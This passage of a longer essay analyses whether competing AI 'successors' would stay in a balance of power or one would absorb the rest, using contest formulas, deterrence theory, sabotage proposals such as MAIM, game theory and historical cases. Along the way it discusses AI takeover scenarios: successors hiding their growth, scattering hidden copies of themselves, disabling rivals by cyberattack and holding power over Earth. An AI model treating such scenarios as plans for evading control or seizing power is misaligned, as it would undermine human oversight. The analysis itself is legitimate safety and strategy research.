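Defenders often have an advantage that the basic formula omits. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a version that multiplies one side's odds by a constant. If a defender wins 80% of the time against an equally armed attacker, that constant is 4. The higher the decisiveness m, the fewer arms an attacker needs to overcome this advantage. For an even chance, it needs sixteen times the defender's arms when m is 0.5, four times when m is 1, and twice as many when m is 2.

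The same defender's advantage changes the repeated contest. Suppose m is 2 and the leader always attacks. Each round squares the ratio of the leader's resources to its rival's and divides the result by four. A leader with three times its rival's resources falls to 2.25 times and then to 1.27 times, while a leader with five times as much rises to 6.25, then 9.8, then 24. A lead below fourfold shrinks, and a larger one grows without limit. Conditions that favour defence might therefore preserve several powers only while none of them is too far ahead.

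Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain that the advantage can shift between attacker and defender as both spend more, which Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe call offence-defence scaling. For example, if a defender's software has 100 flaws and each side finds some of them at random, the attacker can use only the flaws the defender has missed. On average, the attacker has about 1 usable flaw if each side finds 1, 9 if each finds 10, and 25 if each finds 50. The number then falls to 9 if each finds 90 and to none if each finds all 100.

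Garfinkel and Dafoe also analysed ground invasions, using the troop numbers on each side to calculate how many attackers get across the border. A small defending army leaves gaps that an equally small invading army can slip through. If both armies grow, the defender can eventually cover the whole border.

AI successors would probably search for software flaws far more thoroughly than people can, which seems to favour defenders as long as the number of flaws stays roughly constant. But if the successors also wrote a hundred times as much software of the same quality, both sides could search much harder than today and still find only a small fraction of the flaws, so the attacker would keep its advantage.

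The formula with the exponent also assumes that only the ratio of strengths matters, so that 10 units against 5 is the same contest as 100 against 50. The main alternative uses the difference between the two strengths. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that this version is easier to derive from random luck in battle but less common in the literature on conflict. The choice matters a lot when both sides are growing, even at the same rate. If two rivals start with 11 and 10 units and double at the same speed, the ratio formula with m = 1 keeps the leader's chance of winning at 52%. If the difference counts instead, and one unit of advantage gives a 55% chance, the leader's chance rises to 60%, 69%, 83% and 96% after successive doublings.

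I know of no test that would settle which formula suits AI successors.

### When laggards give up

Papazyan (2024), in *Power Consolidation in Groups*, used the difference formula to study how power develops over many rounds. In his model, players build up a stock of power that wears away at a constant rate. In each round they compete for a new prize, which stronger players are more likely to win. Investing quickly costs disproportionately more than investing slowly. Depending on where the players start, power ends up shared equally among all of them, shared among a few, or held by one.

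Competition keeps power evenly spread in small groups, but in large enough groups it must concentrate power among a few players. One reason is that, under the formula, the benefit of a little more power is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the player's chance of winning. This is 0.25 for two equal players but about 0.01 for a hundred, which may be too little to justify the resources needed to keep power from wearing away. Some players then let their power run down, while any player that gets ahead has more to gain from the next unit than the rest do.

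Players who have fallen behind invest less and less, which economists call the discouragement effect. In a contest decided by the difference in power, someone with a 1% chance of winning gains about a twenty-fifth as much from another unit of power as someone with an even chance. A distant laggard gets almost nothing for its effort, so it stops trying. By contrast, the poorer rival fights harder in the model with 160 units against 40, where it could still get nearly half the output by arming.

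By this reasoning, a world with three or four AI successors would be more likely to stay divided than one with hundreds. However, Papazyan assumes that each player cares only about its own period, before a new player replaces it, and he notes that the results change when players are very patient. An AI successor might be more patient than any previous contender. It could keep investing through a long period of poor returns if it thought the leader might stumble later.

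### A lead measured in time

Forecasters usually measure a lead in AI in months, but how much stronger that makes the leader depends on how fast both sides are growing. If a follower is on the same path as the leader but L months behind, and capability doubles every T months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2<sup>L/T</sup>. A three-month lead makes the leader 1.19 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every year, 2 times if it doubles every three months, and 8 times if it doubles every month. When m is 1, the leader's chance of winning is 54% with yearly doubling and 89% with monthly doubling. When m is 2, the chances are 59% and 98%.

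If T stays constant, the ratio does too. Steady exponential growth therefore does not let a leader pull away from a follower that keeps up the same pace, although the absolute difference increases. The ratio widens only if growth accelerates. Suppose that the first doubling takes twelve months and that each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The doublings come faster and faster, and the sum of their lengths is 48 months, so on paper capability becomes infinite after four years. The follower is on the same curve, three months behind:

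| Months until the end of the curve | Time the next doubling takes | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 12 months | 1.16 |
| 24 | 6 months | 1.33 |
| 12 | 3 months | 1.7 |
| 6 | 6 weeks | 2.7 |
| 3 | 3 weeks | 5.3 |
| 1 | 1 week | 28 |

The leader's advantage is still modest a year before the end of the curve and overwhelming in the last month. No real process follows such a curve to the end, because energy, materials or the supply of new ideas would run short first. Once the leader slows down, the follower begins to catch up. If both returned to doubling once a year, a three-month lead would again give the leader a 1.19-fold advantage. An accelerating leader is therefore far stronger for a limited time, and it becomes the sole power only if it uses that time to disable its rivals or take something they cannot get later.

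With diminishing returns, the relative lead shrinks from the start. If capability grows with the square of the time spent, a leader at month 12 is 1.8 times as capable as a follower at month 9. At month 60, a leader with the same three-month lead is only 1.1 times as capable.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's rule, under which the leader wins if its attack takes less time than the rival's lag and defence time combined, can be applied with rough estimates. For someone who expects a lag of months, attacks that take days and defences that take about half as long, they suggest a 70% probability that the lag is longest and the defence time shortest, 20% that the lag is longest and the attack time shortest, and 2% that the defence time is longest. The leader wins in all these cases, so on these estimates its chance of winning is at least 92%. It could be higher because, even when the attack time is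 longest, it might still be less than the lag and defence time combined. The 92% illustrates how to use the model, and it assumes that a lag of months is very long compared with the time an attack takes.

Faster technology can end a balance between rivals even if it helps attack and defence equally. Suppose an attack takes six months to prepare, a defence takes two, and the rival is three months behind the leader. The defence is ready after five months, in time to stop the attack. If better tools halve both preparation times but the rival is still three months behind, the attack is ready after three months and the defence after four, so the leader wins. To keep the balance, the rival's lag has to shrink too.

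The AI researcher Beren Millidge, whose January 2026 essay is one of the fullest arguments for expecting many powers, stated a similar condition. A leader can pull away only if it doubles its capability through self-improvement in much less time than the time by which it leads its nearest competitor. Early theorists imagined doublings in seconds or hours because they expected an AI to think at the speed of a processor. Present systems think far more slowly, and training a new one takes about three to six months. A laboratory three months ahead would therefore complete at most one generation before its rival reached the same point. Adding chips and electricity also takes months or years.

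Millidge thought the returns to self-improvement are probably diminishing, but stressed how uncertain this is. Large language models need twice the training resources for each fixed improvement in the measure that training optimises. Moore's law is a counterexample, since chips improved exponentially for decades without, as far as he knew, a matching growth in spending and staff. He also acknowledged that AIs might learn new skills without retraining, or improve the software around a trained model, and that either could be much faster than training a successor.

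Much of the argument is about bottlenecks. If coding took 40% of a research project's time and AI made it instantaneous, the project would go only 1.7 times as fast, because running experiments, waiting for training and deciding what to try next would take as long as before. If AI could also do 90% of that remaining work instantly, the project would go almost 17 times as fast. The project's speed therefore depends mostly on the stages that AI cannot speed up.

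The leading laboratories might also be further apart than they appear if they keep their best systems private, since outsiders can compare only released systems.

### Outgrowing everyone without a fight

A leader may come to dominate its rivals without attacking them, by growing faster. A country or successor that produces a quarter of the world's output would have to grow about 300-fold relative to everyone else, or a little more than eight doublings, to reach 99%. If its output doubles every year while everyone else grows by 3% a year, it gets there in under nine years. If the others double every thirteen months, it takes more than a century, and if they also double every year, its share doesn't rise.

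Whether the leader can outgrow the rest of the world depends partly on whether others can copy it. Followers who copy everything after a fixed delay are on the same growth path, so the leader can outgrow them only while growth accelerates. The leader can do better if it keeps its methods secret or controls something that others need for growth, such as advanced chips. It might also sell its products abroad, which would help its customers grow.

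Millidge gives a reason size might help AIs more than it helps people. In a simple model of growth, output is proportional to the stock of capital, so a large economy and a small one grow at the same rate if they reinvest the same fraction. Human organisations usually lose some of the benefit of size, because departments pursue their own aims and information travels slowly between people. Copies of one AI might share aims and exchange information many orders of magnitude faster than people, so they could keep the benefits of size far beyond the size at which a company or an empire would lose them.

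In strategy games such as *Civilization*, more land brings more cities, more science and more soldiers, until one player is so far ahead that the outcome is no longer in doubt. Designers add penalties for large empires to slow this down.

An advantage in output does not guarantee control. A successor reduced to 1% of the world's production could keep weapons that make attacking it too damaging for the attacker. A faster-growing successor is more dangerous to the others if they all want something that exists in a fixed amount, such as sunlight near the Sun, because whoever expands fastest can take it first.

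### Coalitions against the leader

Millidge's main objection to the snowball comes from the same games. When people play each other instead of a computer, the weaker players see what is happening and ally against the strongest. After many rounds of diplomacy, he says, the alliances usually settle into two large blocs of nearly equal strength. He expects AIs of roughly similar age to do the same, since a leader that can beat any one rival may still be unable to beat several at once. He concludes that unless self-improvement is very fast, the long-run result is a stable oligopoly of a few powers with unequal strength. Games are weak evidence, as he partly acknowledges, because the players can talk instantly and mostly care only about relative power.

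Suppose three successors have 40, 30 and 30 units of strength. If the leader attacks one of the smaller two while the other stays out, the leader has a 64% chance of winning when m is 2. The winner absorbs the loser's strength, so the bystander then faces a rival with 70 units and has about a 16% chance of winning the next war. If the bystander instead joins the victim at once, the two have 60 units against 40 and a 69% chance of winning. Helping is therefore the better choice, even for a bystander that cares nothing about the victim.

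The allies gain less from trying to destroy the leader. When m is 1, they win 60% of the time. If they then split the total of 100 evenly, each can expect to hold 60% of 50, or 30, which is what it already had, and that is before subtracting its losses in the war. When m is 2, each can expect about 35, so the war would not be worthwhile if each ally lost more than about 5 in fighting it. A coalition therefore has more reason to contain the strongest successor than to destroy it.

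The allies also have to share the spoils. Garfinkel and Skaperdas found that forming groups makes conflict less severe overall. If groups could commit in advance to a division of the prize, the most efficient arrangement would be a single alliance of everyone. Without such a commitment, members have to fight or bargain over the prize after winning it, and managing that second conflict usually takes too many resources for an alliance of everyone to be worthwhile.

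Suppose three successors have 40, 35 and 25 units of resources, and the stronger side always wins. The two weaker ones can defeat the leader together. But if they split its resources in proportion to their own strength, they end up with 58 and 42, and the stronger then defeats its former ally. The successor with 25 should therefore help to weaken the leader but stop short of eliminating it. As long as no successor has more than half of the total, any threatened one can find a partner with an interest in saving it. *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* examines this question for states that fight over the same resource they fight with, and looks for the conditions under which alliances protect every state although nothing can enforce their agreements.

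This protection fails if one successor has more than half of the total strength. To reach that point, the leader in the example has to increase its strength relative to its rivals by 50%. If its strength doubles every month and theirs doubles every two months, this takes about five weeks. If the doubling times are twelve and thirteen months, it takes more than seven years. The weaker successors have to notice the change, agree on a response and act within that time. A leader could make this harder by hiding its growth.

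Rivals may also find it difficult to combine forces. Two successors with 60 units between them must fight with more than two thirds of that strength to outdo a leader with 40, and they could fall short if distrust keeps them from sharing codes, factories or plans. The problem grows with the number of allies. If sixty successors with one unit each face the same leader, each does better by leaving the fighting to the rest, since its own contribution hardly affects the result.

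The leader can also try to divide its opponents. It might promise one of the successors with 30 units a larger share, 35 units, if it stays neutral. This is a poor offer for a successor that looks ahead, because a leader that has absorbed the other rival will have no reason to keep its promise. The offer becomes a good one if the leader can bind itself to the promise in a way the rival can check. The commitment methods that might let AIs avoid war could therefore also help a leader absorb its rivals one at a time.

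A coalition also cannot stop an attack that is over before the coalition forms. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's leader acts as soon as its preparations are complete, and if it can disable all its rivals at once, they never get to combine their strength. Millidge thinks the quickest method would be a cyberattack on competing laboratories' computers. He thinks computer security generally favours defenders, but suspects that a superintelligence would be very good at attacking. Rivals that expected a sudden attack could agree in advance to respond together, but they would need forces that could survive it.

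## Deterrence theory: why a standoff of mutual destruction might not last

A rival has a secure second strike if its forces can survive a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker. When both rivals have one, neither gains by attacking, however unequal they are in other ways. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon follows Thomas Schelling in arguing that nuclear weapons changed relations between states less through their explosive power than by letting a state strike an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 2% of China's, and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear forces protect it from invasion. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power defended it.

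In these conditions the ratio of strengths, which decides the economists' contests, matters much less. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side tends to win. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe, so a weak side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a strong one. A successor whose rivals had grown far stronger could do the same, as long as its threat remained believable.

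### Four requirements

Mutual destruction would keep the peace between AI successors only if four conditions held. Each must have second-strike forces that the other cannot find or disable. Each must be able to tell who attacked it, or an attacker could hope to go unpunished. Each must have something within the other's reach that it cannot bear to lose. And neither can expect to build a defence that would make it permanently invulnerable.

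A nuclear attacker is easy to identify. Satellites can trace a missile to its launch site, and Gwern, in *Colder Wars*, notes that even a bomb smuggled into a port would leave fallout whose mix of isotopes points to the country that made it. Cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations are much easier to hide, as Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND stresses in the Perry World House volume. One successor could damage another's computers many times without the victim being sure whom to retaliate against.

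The more risk an attacker will accept, the more secure a second strike must be to deter it. Suppose two equal successors share a prize of 100, so that peace is worth 50 to each. An attack wins all 100 if it disarms the rival completely, but otherwise brings retaliation that leaves the attacker with nothing. Bostrom's risk-indifferent AI attacks as soon as its chance of complete success passes 50%, whereas governments want far better odds. Katzke and Futerman (2024) remark in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city to do so.

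Deterrence would weaken further if the attacker could keep something after retaliation. If it could keep 30, a 29% chance of success would be enough for it to attack. If it could keep 50, any chance would be enough.

### Better sensors and cyberattacks

Military planners have long studied the disarming first strike, which destroys an enemy's nuclear forces before it can use them. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) warns that a large lead in AI could make such a strike feasible. An AI might combine data from many sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers that people cannot. It might also cripple the networks leaders use to send launch orders.

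Fearon thinks a well-designed force would survive all of this. The attacker would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, airborne bomber and buried cache at nearly the same moment. Such an attack would take thousands of steps, and nobody could rehearse it. If a thousand steps were essential and each worked 99.9% of the time, the whole plan would work only 37% of the time. Fearon adds that even a very capable AI could not be sure of these success rates, because it would have no data from real attacks.

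The defender can also add decoys. Fearon cites an argument by Edward Geist, drawn from theoretical computer science, that no computer could then combine all the sensor data. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, those carrying missiles could move to Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of anti-submarine forces. A cyberattack on launch networks would probably disable them only temporarily, and their owner could isolate them more strictly from outside connections than it does now.

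Part of this reply fits AI successors badly. Fearon allows one exception, an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. He regards near-universal mind control as fanciful and has no answer to it. But a successor is software, so a rival that found a flaw in it might change its decisions directly, without having to locate its missiles. Fearon also relies on human organisations being slow to turn ideas into working weapons, and successors that ran their own factories might be much quicker.

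But the same fear of intrusion could discourage attacks. If each successor suspects that the other has broken into its systems, neither can trust its own attack plan to work. Fearon calls this a possible mild force for peace if both sides are about equally vulnerable to intrusion.

### Hidden copies

Nuclear war threatens people with fire, radiation and failed harvests, but an AI successor could scatter copies of itself in bunkers and on the sea floor, and these would keep running without a biosphere. Threats against living things deter only a successor that needs or values them. If one successor cares about humans and its rival does not, the threat works only against the one that cares, which then has to give way.

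But machines have weaknesses too. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the largest data centres give off too much heat to go underground easily, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, whereas people can grow food in most countries. An AI that survived only as a copy on a disk in a bunker could not mine, build or launch anything, so retaliation could still prevent nearly everything it wanted to do.

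The prospect of a century of rebuilding may not be enough to deter a patient successor. If it expects to use the galaxy for a billion years, a century is a ten-millionth of that time. It has more reason to worry that somebody else would use the century to get ahead.

Suppose again that peace is worth 50 to each of two successors, but that both now keep hidden copies. If A attacks and destroys every copy of B, it wins 100. If it misses some, B retaliates, both lose their industry, and the surviving copies begin an even race to rebuild. That outcome is worth 50 − d to A, where d is its loss from the damage. A should then attack if its chance of destroying every copy of B is greater than d/(50 + d). This threshold is 17% when d is 10, but only 2% when A is patient enough that d is 1.

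But copying protects B from a first strike, just as it protects A from retaliation. If A has a 90% chance of finding each copy of B, independently of the others, it finds all of ten copies 35% of the time and all of fifty copies 0.5% of the time. Even the patient A would hold back against fifty copies. If its chance of finding each copy were 99%, B would need about 400 copies to deter it. Software costs little to copy, so hidden copies could give a more reliable second strike than hidden missiles, as long as some of them controlled weapons.

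This calculation depends heavily on each copy's survival being independent of the others'. A stolen list of locations, or a flaw that all the copies share, could expose every one of them at once. If there is a 5% chance that A has found something like that, B cannot push A's chance of success below 5% by making more copies, and the patient A attacks. The race to rebuild may also be uneven. If striking first gave A a 60% chance of winning that race, A could expect 59 even from a failed attack, which is 9 more than it gets from peace.

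Nuclear states hide their submarines so they can retaliate after an attack, but their cities remain exposed, so each side has much to lose. For an AI successor, the same computers might run the economy, make the decisions and control the weapons. Each computer it hid would make its retaliation more certain but leave its rival less to destroy, which would weaken the rival's ability to deter it. A stable standoff might therefore require each successor to hide enough copies of itself to strike back while leaving valuable industry exposed.

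### Refuges off Earth

A settlement on Mars or among the asteroids would put some of that industry out of reach. If a successor could still gain from there everything that peace on Earth would have brought it, it would have no reason to fear retaliation on Earth, and destruction would no longer be mutual.

To have this effect, the refuge must be able to grow without Earth, because a base that imported its chips would only postpone its owner's defeat. An outpost with weapons but no industry has the opposite effect, because it strengthens its owner's second strike without reducing what the owner can lose. Fearon suggests that a state worried about its missiles could hide nuclear weapons in remote orbits. Gwern imagines fleets that wait silently in deep space, listen for a regular signal from home and set out for revenge if it stops. A standoff would therefore tend to last if weapons moved into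 space before factories, and to end if factories moved first.

If both successors had refuges, they could threaten each other's refuges and territory on Earth. The distances would make it difficult to attack everything at once by surprise. With present rockets, a spacecraft takes about six months or more to reach Mars, so an attacker would have to launch against a refuge there long before it struck on Earth. Gwern notes that today's telescopes could spot the small manoeuvres of a craft like the Space Shuttle as far away as the asteroid belt. The most unstable period would come when one successor was about to have a self-sufficient refuge and the other was not.

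Identifying an attacker would be harder in space than on Earth. An asteroid nudged onto a collision course carries no trace of who moved it. Gwern raises this problem about war between stars, where it would be worse, but three or more successors working in the outer solar system would face it too. A victim that retaliated against the wrong one would make a second enemy.

### Weapons that are not finished

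A new weapon or defence can upset a standoff even before it is operational. If A will have a reliable missile shield in two years, B will then lose its ability to retaliate after a first strike, so B has a reason to start a preventive war before the shield is ready.

An all-out attack by B would bring on the destruction it wants to avoid. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect a threatened state to consider a limited attack on the data centres and chip factories behind the project, using cyberweapons, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones. Suppose B has 50 now and would be left with 10 once the shield worked. If a limited attack has a 70% chance of preserving the 50 and a 30% chance of escalating and leaving B with nothing, B can expect 35 on average from attacking, so it should take the risk.

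B might do better still by finding a way around the shield. Fearon lists several:

- missiles that change course unpredictably
- large numbers of decoys
- underwater drones released near ports
- small bombs smuggled into the enemy's country in advance, by the routes that drug smugglers use

Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because of American missile defences. So even a perfect missile shield would leave A vulnerable, and if B knew this it would have less reason to strike early. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues more cautiously that rivals may be able to restore the balance with the same technologies that upset it, although it is not yet apparent how.

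Fearon thinks an arms race to restore a second strike would bring risks of its own. He worries less about a planned first strike than about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. Mistaken beliefs could have the same effect as real weapons. Sarah Kreps, in another chapter of the Perry World House volume, argues that the most dangerous time in a race for advanced AI is the long period in which nobody knows how close a rival has come. She proposes shortening it by moving quickly, and openly enough for rivals to follow each other's progress. She acknowledges that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage.

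### A small risk every year

A standoff can also break down by accident, after a false alarm or a misread exercise. If the chance of this is 1% each year, the standoff will more likely than not end within 69 years. It has a 37% chance of lasting a century (0.99^100) and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk could be no more than about 7 in 10 million.

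But the yearly risk could fall as the rivals learn to avoid crises. If it starts at 1% and halves every fifty years, the standoff has about a 48% chance of lasting forever. If it halves every twenty years, the chance is about 75%.

Uncertainty about the risk also makes a long peace more likely than the simple calculation implies. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average is still 1%, but the chance of a peaceful century rises to 53%. After such a century, the probability that the lower figure was right would be 86%.

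AI successors could make deterrence more or less likely to fail. Kreps expects advanced AI to help governments foresee how a rival would interpret a move. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, argue that AI could make the nuclear world far more dangerous even if all second-strike forces stay secure, by encouraging arms races and riskier postures and by leaving too little time to respond. Successors would also make many more decisions in a year than governments do. If they fit a human century of crisis diplomacy into each calendar year, and each human-speed year carried a 1% risk of failure, the risk per calendar year would be 63%. Risks from ageing hardware or solar storms would not grow with the pace of decisions.

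A standoff can also end without a war. If there is a 1% chance of war each year and a 2% chance that the rivals merge or sign a treaty they can enforce, war comes first only a third of the time. Because the risk of war adds up over time, there is good reason to doubt that threats alone could keep the peace for as long as a galaxy lasts, but much less reason to expect that one side will conquer the others.

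### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a standoff that would begin earlier, before any AI could disarm a state. They expect powerful states to see a rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence as a threat to their survival, and to sabotage it. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state might first interfere covertly with a model's training, then escalate to open cyberattacks, bombing data centres and wider hostilities. To deter the most dangerous projects without a war, states would tell one another how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and agree to inspections.

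Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each side threatens to strike first, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat to strike back. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this inverts the logic that kept the nuclear peace, and that the two sides would watch each other with near-paranoid suspicion. He also doubts that the United States or China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He proposes instead that each state promise restraint and disperse, hide and protect its AI infrastructure, so that an early attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise put resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it.

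Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states are tempted to sabotage their rivals whether or not anyone organises it, and that MAIM would make this more predictable. In their view, MAIM does not depend on retaliation or attribution, because sabotage stops a project even if the victim never learns who did it. They intend it as a temporary measure, to work for some years until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

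Most of the other criticism concerns what rivals can see, how much progress they would tolerate before attacking and how much time they would have. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), describes a scenario in which the American government sees China stockpiling chips, concludes that China is close to superintelligence and attacks, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. The American government could also miss a real breakthrough if it only counted chips and data centres. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a strong model that had needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. A state that expects its rival to attack on suspicion has a reason to attack first. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*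 also questions the common assumption that great powers would recognise the critical threshold before anyone crossed it.

MAIM's supporters suggest drawing the line at a large fleet of AIs doing AI research without human help. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that research becomes automated gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Once it crossed the line, it might need very little time to turn its AI into a decisive weapon. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out exactly how destructive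 it would have to be.

MIRI's David Abecassis thinks the automated research could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja think months or years are more likely. If spies needed a month to confirm what was happening and saboteurs needed two more weeks to act, the threat of sabotage would work only if the research took months or years.

The threat of sabotage may also be too weak. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) points out that a state that gives up its project loses much the same thing as a state whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. MIRI adds that sabotage tends to delay a project more than stop it. Developers can restart training from a saved version of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only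 about 11% of those it could have reached. In exercises where people play the American and Chinese governments, the two sides often sabotage each other's AI projects, which slows both projects without stopping them.

The proposal would work differently for AI successors. An attack on a successor's data centres would destroy part of the successor itself, a heavier loss than a cancelled project, and a delay could make it fall behind its rivals. But successors in control of the Earth would already have passed every limit that MIRI or Hendrycks would set. MAIM is therefore more relevant to whether such a world comes about, and how many successors it contains, than to whether they could keep the peace afterwards.

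### The race as a game

In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the competition between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest, the two countries choose once, simultaneously, whether to cooperate or sabotage. Both would grow fastest if both cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging, no matter what the other does, so both sabotage. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the first column of payoffs below has the same structure. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Root.

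| A's choice | B's choice | Payoff to A | Payoff to A if sabotage endangers both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Sabotage | Cooperate | 4 | 2.5 |
| Cooperate | Sabotage | 0 | −1.5 |
| Sabotage | Sabotage | 2 | −1 |

Root then adds repeated play, the option of a pre-emptive strike and "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might bring, and finds that each makes the competition fiercer and less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition usually helps rivals cooperate. With the payoffs in the first column, a player that would face permanent sabotage after one betrayal should cooperate if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one. But if a wonder weapon raised the gain from unanswered sabotage from 4 to 10, the player would have to value the next round at least seven eighths as much. If the weapon settled the contest for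 good, there would be no later round in which to punish its owner.

In the last version, Root includes dangers that build up over time and threaten everyone, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, or AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. These dangers could make it possible for the two states to cooperate in limiting the spread of the technology. In the second column of payoffs, each side that chooses sabotage adds a danger that lowers both sides' payoffs by 1.5. A still prefers sabotage if it expects B to sabotage, but prefers cooperation if it expects B to cooperate. With these numbers, A should cooperate if it thinks B is more likely than not to do so.

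Katzke and Futerman build a similar argument from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race for superintelligence: that it would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Without defending either assumption, they argue that anyone who accepts both should expect the race to be disastrous. Rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it was finished. Its builders might lose control of a system strong enough to defeat a superpower. If they kept control, the system would give them so much power at home that a democracy would probably not survive.

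A state could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, could not detect the project, or believed they might win the race. The first contradicts the assumption that states are informed, and rivals are unlikely to miss a project that needs so much hardware. If rivals believed they might win, the outcome of the race would be in doubt. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only if it believes others will. A verification system that could show that no state was racing would therefore remove the need to race.

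*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* compares the nuclear standoff to the stag hunt, a game with the same two stable outcomes, in which hunters catch a stag if they trust each other and settle for rabbits if they do not. The comparison holds because each side can safely retaliate but not safely strike first. Once one side thinks it can strike first safely, it is better off attacking even if it trusts its rival completely.

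Whether trust is possible depends largely on verification. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. Inspection has worked under those conditions in the past. MIRI, by contrast, observes that AI systems improve broadly, so a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably better at AI research too. Successors would be even harder to inspect, because the same AI could run a successor's economy and plan its wars. Inspectors would have to find out what a successor intended as well as what it was building, and to learn its intentions they would need to read its code.

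### When nobody wins

If deterrence failed completely, retaliation would follow, and there might be no victor able to take over. A successor that still had robots, a power supply and a way to make chips could rebuild alone. The chips would be the hardest part. As Miles Brundage notes in the Perry World House volume, most of the best AI hardware comes from American designers such as NVIDIA, working with TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. If successors still depended on so few sites, a war could leave their copies running on old chips that nobody could replace. Human survivors would need working farms but could live without chips.

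Even a small remnant of machine industry could recover quickly. If it started with a millionth of its pre-war output and doubled every year, it would recover fully in twenty years. A human economy that fell as far and then grew at 3% a year would need about 470 years. If machine industry survived on only one side, its owner would probably become the single winner after a delay of decades. If some survived on both sides, the contest would resume between weaker rivals. If a third successor had stayed out of the war, it would take the lead.

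If no successor could rebuild, people in places the war had spared might still hold stored copies of the AIs, and they would know that such machines were possible. Their descendants would eventually have to decide whether to build them again, so the question of who controls the future would reopen under conditions nobody can foresee. If no people survived either, the galaxy could be settled from Earth only by ships that had already left and could manage without it.

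A standoff can therefore fail without producing one winner. If it is 90% likely to fail, and a third of failures would leave no successor able to rebuild, the chance that a single successor emerges from it is at most 60%. But the two probabilities are connected, because each successor has less reason to start a war that is likely to leave nobody able to rebuild. Any war that did happen would then be more likely to have begun by accident.

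## The historical record: when rival powers balanced and when one absorbed the rest

States have lived for thousands of years with no authority above them, so their history is the nearest thing to a test of whether rivals in that position end up under one power. Most twentieth-century political scientists expected that they would not. According to balance-of-power theory, best known in Kenneth Waltz's 1979 version, states that want to survive respond to a would-be ruler by allying against it, building up their own strength or copying its methods. Millidge similarly expects weaker AIs to combine against the strongest. But nearly all the evidence for the theory came from Europe after 1500 and from the twentieth century.

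### Balance outside Europe

A team of political scientists and historians tested balance-of-power theory in a 2007 article, *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History*, and a companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007). The book's eight case studies include the Middle East under Assyria (900–600 BC), the Greek cities and Persia, the Mediterranean during Rome's rise, ancient India and China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The contributors asked whether power stayed divided among two or more strong states, and whether states had at least tried to balance. The outcome in these cases was hegemony "over and over again", so the second question gave the theory a fairer chance. Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the subject in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and likewise found strong grounds for rejecting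 the idea that balance is the normal condition of international politics.

Hegemony, however, requires less control than Bostrom's singleton. Kaufman and colleagues define it as effective control over another state's foreign policy, and class a system as hierarchical once one power dominates most of it. Ming China's authority over Korea and Vietnam counts as hegemony, although both countries governed themselves. Rome, their model of a single empire, still had the Parthian Empire and the German tribes on its borders. The cases are therefore good evidence that balancing often fails, but weaker evidence that one power ends up with everything. Eight cases are also too few, and too different from one another, to estimate the probability that one AI successor would dominate the others.

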